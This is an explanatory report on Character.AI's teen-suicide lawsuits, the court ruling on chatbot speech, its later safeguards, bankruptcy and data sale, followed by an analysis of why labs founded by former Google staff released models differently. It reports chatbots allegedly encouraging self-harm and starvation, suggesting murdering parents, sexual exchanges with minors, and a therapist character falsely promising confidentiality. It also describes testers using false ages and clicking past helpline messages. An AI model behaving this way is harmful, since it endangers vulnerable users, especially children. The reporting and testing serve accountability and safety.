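Two Texas families sued in December 2024. In one case, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to screen time limits.

Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023, aged 13. Her parents say that she grew attached to a character from a video game, that other characters had sexual conversations with her, and that she withdrew from her friends and family. Juliana died only 14 months after Character.AI opened to the public and more than three months before Sewell, though her parents sued almost a year after Garcia did.

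The CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported in December 2025 that Juliana had told the app's characters 55 times that she intended to take her own life. The Kentucky Attorney General notes that the app never alerted her parents or sought other help for her. A filter could easily miss one such remark or mistake it for part of a story, but missing 55 suggests that Character.AI had no working system for noticing when a child was in danger, even though it stored the conversations on its servers.

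The families' claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. A product liability claim depends on whether the app's design was unreasonably dangerous, much as it would for a car with bad brakes.

A few lawsuits can't show how common serious harm was. Nolan cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. Most of them presumably came to no serious harm, but a product with millions of users can endanger many children even if it is safe for nearly all its users.

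### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its characters' replies. It said users have a right to receive speech whatever its source. It also pointed to earlier cases in which courts had refused to hold the makers of songs and games responsible for a suicide.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why words produced by a language model were speech. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were, which left the company free to argue the point again later.

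Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. An app's failure to check ages is clearly a matter of design, while a character's gloomy opinions about life are ideas. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a character staying in its role when a child mentions suicide. The harm comes through words, but the company could have designed the app to interrupt the role-play.

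At this early stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Websites often use another defence, Section 230, a law that generally protects them from liability for what their users post. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that it can't protect Character.AI, because the company's own model writes the replies. That seems right in most cases. Even if a user invented a character and described it as cruel, the model still generates what the character says to a particular child.

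### Google's responsibility

The families' lawyers argued that Google was partly responsible because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA. Conway let Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped Character.AI distribute it.

Google denied responsibility. In Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026), a Google spokesman says the company played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Character.AI had trained its own model from scratch, which supports Google's position. The founders took mainly their knowledge from Google, and an employer isn't normally liable for everything former employees do with what they learned.

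Google's later connections with Character.AI are more of a problem for Google. It began selling the company computing power in 2023, before either child died, so it was helping to run the service. Its licence-and-hire deal came in August 2024, after both deaths, and could hardly have contributed to them.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the Garcia case and several others. Nolan reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case that October. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling on speech.

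### What employees and founders knew

The Information reported in 2025 that some Character.AI employees had worried about how the products were affecting young users before Google made its deal. In September 2024 Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, told staff that growth had slowed partly because pupils were going back to school. His explanation makes sense only if many users were of school or college age, so the company's leaders knew by then that they had a young audience, whatever ages people had entered when they signed up. Google had reportedly warned them about teenagers' safety earlier that year.

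*60 Minutes* interviewed a former Google employee who said that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had known their original chatbot technology could be dangerous. Both men had co-written the LaMDA paper and its warnings, so the interview adds little to the written record of what they knew, but it is much harder to show that they expected a child to die.

The Kentucky Attorney General makes the strongest version of the accusation, that the founders launched Character.AI before completing the safety work their own paper had called for. This is largely true, because the paper left the problem of users' trust being exploited to later research, and the company launched seven months after the paper's final version. Shazeer was open about his experimental approach, and in January 2023 he compared the work to chemistry "in the days of alchemy", when people tried things to see what happened.

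But parts of Kentucky's account don't fit the dates. The complaint says the founders left Google despite knowing about the controversy over Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. They had left in late 2021, and Lemoine went public in June 2022. They could have learned from the controversy before their September launch, but not before they resigned.

The complaint also says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google had considered the technology too dangerous to release. But in the April 2023 interview it quotes, he was only guessing at Google's motives, and his guess fits concern about reputation at least as well as concern about users' safety.

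### Tests with children's accounts

Several outsiders tested the service by posing as teenagers. In November 2024, a month after Character.AI announced new protections for minors, a Futurism reporter registered as a 16-year-old and talked to a character that promoted anorexia and encouraged extreme dieting and exercise. The Kentucky Attorney General points out that a warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation.

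Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the results of a larger test in September 2025. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to characters for 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category, with 296 exchanges, was grooming or sexual exploitation.

An ordinary child wouldn't necessarily meet harmful replies at that rate, because the researchers were looking for them and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The result is still damaging to the company, because the accounts were registered as belonging to minors and the conversations should have come under the stricter rules for teenagers.

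*60 Minutes* covered further tests after Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat. Researchers gave a false age and got in. They could click past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts and carry on. One chatbot, posing as the American football player Travis Kelce, talked to a supposed teenager about taking cocaine together.

### Safeguards after each lawsuit

Character.AI introduced its main protections for teenagers soon after lawsuits or investigations. The dates come mostly from the company's announcements, which the Kentucky Attorney General cites.

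| Date | What had happened | What Character.AI announced | Could it have existed at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sued that day | A helpline message after certain phrases, a notice after an hour's use, a clearer disclaimer, changes to the model for minors | Yes, though the model changes needed more work |
| 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | A separate model for teenagers, who could use only reviewed characters and no longer publish their own | Partly |
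| 25 March 2025 | Texas had been investigating the company since December | Reports to parents on the time their child spent and the characters they talked to | Yes |
| 29 October 2025 | Three more families had sued in September, and federal regulators were investigating chatbots | No open-ended chat for under-18s from late November, and new age checks | The age limit could, but reliable age checks were harder |

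Character.AI must have started work on the October 2024 measures before Garcia filed her lawsuit, because it can't have built them in a day. The order of events doesn't prove that each lawsuit caused the next change. Teenagers used the service for more than two years before the company announced most of these protections.

Some of these measures needed almost no new technology. A program can look for phrases about suicide and display a helpline number, as Google Search already did, and it can tell when someone has been online for an hour. These measures would not have identified every child in danger, and a child can ignore them, but a company with 22 employees could have built them.

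A separate model for teenagers would have been harder for a start-up struggling to pay for one model. The founders' own LaMDA paper suggested using different safety thresholds for different applications, which would have been cheaper. Character.AI could have blocked more doubtful replies to users whose stated age was under 18. It was too small to review millions of characters, but it could have let teenagers talk only to a few dozen that its staff had written and checked.

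The simplest protection was to admit only adults. That would have kept out children who gave their real age and made it clear to parents that the product wasn't meant for children. The company would have lost users, and some teenagers would have lied about their age, as they did later. In June 2025 the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a chatbot tells them. Google's researchers had not tested LaMDA on children, so the founders had no evidence from that research that it would be safe for children.

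The later safeguards had gaps. The reports for parents did not include children's conversations with characters, and a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, it still offered them Stories, which let them set up scenes between characters. Kentucky alleges that some of these scenes included explicit relationships and violence.

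Nolan reports that the families' lawyers also worried about suddenly cutting teenagers off from characters they had come to depend on. An adults-only rule at launch would have prevented teenagers from forming those attachments. By 2025 the company had to choose between leaving them with a product it considered unsuitable and taking away something that some of them relied on.

Character.AI called its 2025 restrictions "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That description was fair for open-ended chat. Google, for example, was then extending Gemini to younger children.

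### Kentucky's case

Kentucky sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas on 8 January 2026, in the same week as news of the settlements. The families had sought compensation for particular children, while the state wanted a court order to make the product safer and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Its case relies heavily on the difference between what the company promised and what it did. The company said on its website in early 2024 that its product should never produce replies likely to harm users.

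Kentucky had obtained company records and users' complaints, but many details were blacked out in the first public version of its filing. In October the state filed a version without the redactions. Horwitz describes conversations from 2025 in which one chatbot insulted a user's appearance and told them to starve, and another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025 a user complained to the help centre that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. According to Kentucky, the help centre sent an automated reply saying it would look into the report.

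All of these examples came after the company introduced its 2024 safeguards. They are from users' own conversations and complaints, which makes them harder to dismiss than tests by campaigners. But Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, and the state does not give every user's age. A few examples from a service with around 20 million monthly users also don't show how often such replies occurred.

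In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reported trying the service after the details came out and failing to reproduce the behaviour. The newer safeguards may have worked, but one reporter's attempt is a very small test.

### The bankruptcy and fast release

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky filed the fuller complaint. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets.

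Character.AI's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which comes to about $100 million a year.

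Character.AI's financial trouble began before the lawsuits, when subscriptions covered only a small part of its costs. After its founders left, the company stopped developing its own models and used open ones from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* says this reduced development expenses but left the company with operating costs of millions a month. By August 2025 it was looking for a buyer or more funding.

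The lawsuits probably made all of this worse, because settlements and lawyers cost money and investors would have hesitated to put more into a company that several states were investigating. The restrictions on teenagers may also have reduced its income. But without the settlement amounts and detailed accounts, nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss came from litigation and how much from running a popular chatbot that few people paid for.

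The bankruptcy is poor evidence that releasing quickly was a bad business decision. A slower Character.AI would have faced the same computing bills and might have run out of money earlier, with fewer users to show investors. The early launch attracted the audience that helped make the company valuable, and the founders had returned to Google two years before it failed.

The alleged harm to children is better evidence than the bankruptcy against the way Character.AI released its product, and it would be just as serious if the company had made a profit. Speed was only part of the problem. A slower release would have helped only if the company had used the time to study the app's effects on people. If Shazeer and De Freitas had waited until 2024 and then launched the same app for thirteen-year-olds, without a helpline message or any way of noticing a child in distress, the delay would have protected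 nobody after the launch. Launching just as quickly but only for adults might have kept most of the children in these lawsuits from ever using the app.

### The auction and the children's chats

In the auction on 1 December 2026, Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million. The licence does not include the app or users' conversations. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, calling some of the chatbots sexually exploitative and dangerous to children.

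Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The two bids together equal about a twentieth of Character.AI's $1 billion valuation in 2023.

Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it to make the opening bid in November. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the bidder only on condition that the backer be named. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

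The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They said it would transfer the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. In some of those chats, users told characters posing as therapists or doctors about self-harm and eating disorders. The records also included internet addresses and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it flagged. The scores show that the company monitored some users, but not when it began or what it did for those with high scores.

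According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the states complained that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. They also cited the company's statement to users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But Bot Mutiny reports elsewhere that the policy did not rule out transferring data to a new owner. Character.AI could argue that transferring an entire service with its users is different from selling a list of users. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman to examine the question.

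Jones reports that when two consumer groups tested a chatbot posing as a therapist, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

Character.AI answered the main objection the day after the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that the buyer would keep running the platform and needed the data to give people continued access to their accounts and chats. It also said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive any under-18 accounts or their associated data.

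That is a significant concession, but its effect depends on how the company identifies children. For years it accepted whatever age a user entered, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still count as an adult. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account. The states' objection covers chats people wrote as minors, even if they are adults now.

Character.AI says it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. In 2022 federal regulators made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models it had built with data improperly collected from children under 13. Jones wants the court to delay the sale until it knows what went into Character.AI's models.

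A new owner could also reverse the restrictions on teenagers, which were voluntary, as the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warned in October. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the company's safety and privacy standards. It may have less freedom than the states feared, because chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after Character.AI expects to complete the sale.

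As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed approval from Brendan Shannon, the bankruptcy judge in Delaware, who had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

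## Whether working at Google explains what the founders did

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas said they launched Character.AI quickly because Google would not launch anything. Google is therefore part of the explanation in at least one case. But people can leave an employer with skills, a determination to do something differently, or both. Researchers have studied both effects in older industries, which have many more companies to compare.

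### What founders take with them

*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) followed the makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 companies that entered the industry in those years, 40 were "spin-outs", whose founders had worked for an existing disk-drive company in the previous year.

The researchers scored each company on two kinds of know-how. For technology, they compared how densely a company's drives stored data with the best drives of the same size. A company that fitted 60 megabytes into a square inch when the leader fitted 100 would score 0.6. For skill at reaching the market, they counted how often a company was among the first to sell a new size of drive.

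Spin-outs resembled the companies their founders had left. A third of the spin-outs from market pioneers were pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8% of other spin-outs. Technological know-how also carried over, but modestly. If one parent company scored 1 on know-how and another scored 0.5, the first one's spin-out would typically score about 0.075 higher, other things being equal.

Companies that were strong in either technology or marketing produced more spin-outs, but being strong in both reduced the number. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that engineers become frustrated when their employer shelves their inventions. That fits Google in 2021, which had an excellent chatbot and wouldn't release it. Two disk-drive makers, Quantum and Control Data, kept their staff partly by setting up subsidiaries to pursue new products. Sundar Pichai asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay at Google, but he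 didn't promise to launch their chatbot.

This research measured know-how, not caution. Its findings make it likely that the founders learned at Google how to build a chatbot and filter its replies, but they don't show whether the founders would want a strict filter. Anthropic doesn't count as a Google spin-out under the research's definition, because its founders came from OpenAI.

### Why people leave

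In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009; journal article 2010), Klepper and Thompson looked at well-known companies that former employees founded in the car, semiconductor and laser industries. Many of the founders had left after an argument about strategy. For example, the laser company Spectra-Physics considered making a much smaller laser for scanners but decided against it. A research manager who had worked on the idea left to help found Uniphase, which developed hand-held scanners.

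In their mathematical model, a company's value depends on how close its strategy comes to the best one:

value = A − (θ − x)²

Here x is the company's strategy, θ is the best strategy, which nobody knows for certain, and A is the company's value if x equals θ. Because the gap between x and θ is squared, doubling the gap quadruples the loss in value. The model has four steps.

1. Each manager estimates the best strategy from personal experience and from what colleagues report.
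2. The company adopts an average of these estimates, giving more weight to managers with more influence.
3. A manager who disagrees believes that the company is losing the square of the gap between its strategy and the manager's own estimate.
4. When that loss reaches the cost of starting a company, the manager leaves and follows that estimate.

Colleagues who kept sharing honest estimates would normally end up agreeing. To allow for lasting disagreement, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the others, who don't realise it and give everyone's opinion equal weight.

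In an invented example, 0 means keeping a chatbot in the laboratory and 10 means opening it to everyone. A researcher thinks 8 is best, while the executives agree on a much lower number.

| Situation | Executives' estimate | Researcher's influence | Company's strategy | Loss the researcher sees | Cost of starting a company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 10% | 2.6 | 5.4² ≈ 29 | 36 | Stays |
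| A rival's chatbot causes a scandal | 1 | 10% | 1.7 | 6.3² ≈ 40 | 36 | Leaves |
| Investors become keener | 2 | 10% | 2.6 | 5.4² ≈ 29 | 25 | Leaves |
| The researcher gets an equal say | 2 | 50% | 5 | 3² = 9 | 36 | Stays |

In the first row, the company's strategy is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. A researcher who leaves to start a new company sets its strategy at 8.

The original model has only one decision, but we can add a second, about how strictly to filter sexual content, on which everyone chooses 7. The researcher has no reason to change it, so the new company will probably choose 7 too. Together with the disk-drive findings, the extended model predicts that founders will keep their old employer's skills and the practices they agreed with, and reverse the decision they fought over.

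A resignation doesn't show who was right, though. The model assumes that the person who leaves is better informed, but other economists have explained similar departures by assuming that everyone is overconfident. The model also measures success by the company's value, so a successful strategy could still harm users.

### How well disagreement fits the four labs

Character.AI fits the model best. Its founders had fought for a public launch, and they launched as soon as they could, though they filtered sexual content. But there is no record that they ran the trial with outside researchers that they had once requested from Google. Under the model, they would have run one if they had thought it was the best strategy. They may have wanted the trial only as a first step towards a launch.

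Mustafa Suleyman's account also fits. On a podcast covered by ITPro, he said "we were desperate to try and ship" LaMDA. At Inflection he released a chatbot, but only after months of testing and with strict limits on what it would do. This is consistent with the explanation, since he had objected to never launching, not to testing. But the explanation fits a little too easily, because without a record of founders' views from before they left Google, anything they kept from it can count as something they never disputed.

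In Sequoia's *Open sourcing the AI ecosystem*, a conversation from March 2024, Arthur Mensch complains that AI labs stopped building on one another's published research in 2022, which he says was how the field had advanced. He calls the paper on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model he had worked on, the last important one of its kind that Google published. Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point out that people also start companies to continue old ideas their employers are abandoning. Mensch's company, Mistral, could be an example.

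However, Mistral didn't bring back DeepMind's practice of publishing its methods, which Mensch missed. Mistral publishes its weights, which DeepMind hadn't done, but it keeps much of its method private. When an audience member asked whether Mistral would share its training recipe, Mensch said no, because the market was too competitive.

Mistral's release practice looks much more like Meta's than DeepMind's, so its habit of publishing weights more likely came from Meta. Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes that Mistral's founders had been core contributors to both Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and Llama, the family of models whose weights Meta had shared. Mistral's skill at training small models on a lot of data therefore came partly from DeepMind.

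Anthropic's founding was only indirectly a reaction to Google. According to Bloomberg (2025), Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to lead AI, and some OpenAI employees later left to start Anthropic partly because of concerns about OpenAI. If disagreement explains Anthropic's caution, it was mainly with OpenAI.

### Other developers

All four labs have founders who worked at Google, so comparing them only with each other can't show whether working there affected what the founders did. Comparing them with other developers helps somewhat, although several of those developers also have links to Google.

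| Developer | Link to Google | A release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Two of its three founders had worked at Google Brain | In 2021 it offered its language models to developers through a hosted service, without a consumer chatbot |
| Adept | Its founders included two authors of Google's transformer paper | In September 2022 it showed ACT-1, a model that operates software, in videos and opened a waiting list |
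| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI | It released nothing in its first two years |
| OpenAI | Sutskever was a co-founder, and Dario Amodei led work on GPT-2 | It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 |
| Meta | No comparable link | It opened the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. That November it withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days |
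| Replika | None known | It removed erotic role-play from its companion app in February 2023 |

Google alumni did not all behave alike. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2022 that Character.AI was the only company run by former Google employees that was aiming directly at consumers.

Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme case. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article, says Sutskever and two co-founders started the company in June 2024 with one goal and one product, and planned to "scale in peace". Outsiders don't know when Safe Superintelligence had a finished model to withhold, so its case isn't quite the same as Google's refusal to release LaMDA. By late August 2026, investors were hinting that the company's first release was close.

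### A smaller reputation

Jeff Dean told Google's staff that a start-up had less reputation to lose. If reputation alone explains how cautious a lab is, all four labs should have released their models quickly, with few controls, and become more careful as they grew.

Character.AI and Mistral did release quickly, and Mistral was more careful with Mistral Large 4 than with its first model. But Anthropic held Claude back when few people had heard of the company, and later dropped its promise to pause when it had a much larger reputation to protect. Safe Superintelligence also released nothing, although it had no existing products to protect.

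Meta was as famous as Google, but it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public while Google was still restricting access to LaMDA. Users quickly got offensive remarks out of BlenderBot, and The Spokesman-Review names it alongside Microsoft's Tay as a reason for big companies to avoid public scrutiny. Meta released Galactica three months after BlenderBot 3. A famous company has a reputation to lose, but its executives decide how much of it to risk. Meta's executives may have thought they had less to lose than Google because people didn't rely on Facebook for correct answers.

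### The product and its revenue

If this explanation is right, a lab releases its models in whatever way most helps its product. Character.AI needed a large audience and a constant supply of new characters, so it would open to everyone. Anthropic would sell reliable models to businesses. Inflection, which hoped to sell subscriptions, would make Pi pleasant and trustworthy, and Mistral would publish weights to win over developers who want to run models themselves.

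The evidence is strongest for Mistral. Mensch told McKinsey that publishing its models had created "enormous demand" and put it ahead of five-year-old companies in adoption. Goldman (2025) reports in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mensch wanted to focus on open models again to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mistral also kept some of its best models closed so that it could sell them. When Gil relayed a question about this in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch said that paid features would sustain the business.

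Revenue also explains Meta's behaviour fairly well. Meta had no search engine for a chatbot to undermine, so it didn't face Google's innovator's dilemma. Klepper and Thompson discuss an older theory that new companies form to pursue ideas an established company rejected because they threatened its existing business.

But several decisions went against a lab's commercial interests. Character.AI refused to sell an unfiltered chatbot, even though it received thousands of requests for one and Replika had paying subscribers. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before OpenAI.

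Inflection raised about $1.5 billion, according to Suleyman. Fortune (2023) questioned whether a safe but "deliberately dull" chatbot was a good business strategy. Fortune reported that when Suleyman left for Microsoft in 2024, he said Inflection had a million daily users but hadn't found an effective business model.

Caution can also shape a founder's choice of product. Suleyman left coding and essay writing out of Pi partly to make it safer. Someone who saw only the finished product might wrongly conclude that he left them out only because a companion chatbot didn't need them.

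### ChatGPT

If ChatGPT changed what everyone thought acceptable, we would expect labs to have held back before 30 November 2022 and released more freely afterwards. Anthropic did this with Claude, as did Google with Bard. Mensch told Gil that he and his co-founders had been "waiting for the hour, and the hour came with GPT", though he meant the opportunity to start a company more than any change in safety standards.

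Character.AI is the exception because it opened before ChatGPT, and BlenderBot 3 was released even earlier. ChatGPT helps explain when the other three labs released something, but not what they released. Within ten months of ChatGPT's release, Inflection had launched a chatbot with a long list of limits and Mistral had published a model with no moderation.

Galactica also shows that public reaction depended on more than timing. Meta took the demo down after scientists complained that it produced convincing nonsense. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up but became hugely popular. People may have been more forgiving of a general chatbot than of a tool that Meta had presented as an aid to science.

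### Law and investors

Character.AI, Anthropic and Inflection all started in California, but they made very different decisions about the same kind of technology. If law had set their limits, they should have behaved alike until the rules changed. Mistral, the least restrictive of the four at first, was based in Europe, where lawmakers were preparing much stricter rules. Mensch complained to Sequoia that European governments tended "to over-regulate a bit too fast".

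Law explains later changes to the chatbots better than the founders' time at Google does. Inflection wrote its crisis protocol to comply with a California law, and Character.AI restricted teenagers while it faced lawsuits and investigations. Replika removed erotic role-play soon after Italy's data protection authority, citing risks to children, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. It restored the feature for long-standing users the following month. But none of the four labs seems to have based its first release on legal requirements.

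Investors might have pushed the founders towards a quick launch, and Character.AI's investors did praise its growth. But Andreessen Horowitz backed Character.AI, whose chatbot was open to almost anyone; Mistral, which published its models' weights; and Safe Superintelligence, which had released nothing.

Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Money can therefore make it easier to delay a launch, as well as encourage one. In Klepper and Thompson's model, investors mostly affect whether someone can afford to leave, and the founder then chooses the strategy. Investors may also pick founders whose plans they already like, which would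 make it hard to tell who influenced whom.

### What the founders believed

The founders' own ideas about danger may explain more than any of this. Anthropic's founders feared that a race to build powerful AI could end in catastrophe, so holding Claude back made sense to them. Mensch told Gil that existential risk was "ill-defined" and had little evidence behind it. He also said that generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior", so he would have seen little risk in publishing a text model. He was more worried about imitated voices and deepfakes, which he said Mistral had avoided.

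Mensch's claim about text was too strong, given how readily Mistral 7B answered questions about suicide and murder. His beliefs also suited his business, as Anthropic's do now that a reputation for safety attracts customers and recruits. But Amodei and Mensch had both worked in Google's AI laboratories and reached almost opposite conclusions about the risk, so Google didn't teach them the same attitude to releasing AI.

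### The limits of the evidence

Four labs are too few to distinguish between this many explanations. Suppose each explanation predicted whether each lab would be cautious, with no more accuracy than a coin toss. Any one explanation would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right about all four labs. With five independent explanations, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one was right about all four by luck. The real explanations overlap and the labs' decisions are more complicated than yes or no, so it is even easier to find a pattern after the fact.

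These companies are also famous, often because of their release decisions. Character.AI would get much less attention if it had stayed in private testing. Some former Google employees may have started labs, held back their models and run out of money without anyone noticing, which would make Google alumni look bolder than they were. Agarwal and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including every disk-drive maker they could find, however small. A similar study of AI labs would have to list all those founded by former Google employees, along with a comparable group founded by others, and record their release decisions before looking at what became of them.

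Much of the evidence about motives comes from founders looking back. Mensch stressed the loss of open research when he spoke to Sequoia, the arrival of GPT when he spoke to Gil, and his long friendship with his co-founders and the speed of the field when he spoke to McKinsey. All of these could be true, but he didn't say how much each mattered. Suleyman has given different accounts of why Google refused to launch LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas's case is better documented, because former colleagues remember the two asking Google to release a chatbot while they still worked there. There is no comparable record of Mensch or Amodei arguing with Google over releasing a model.
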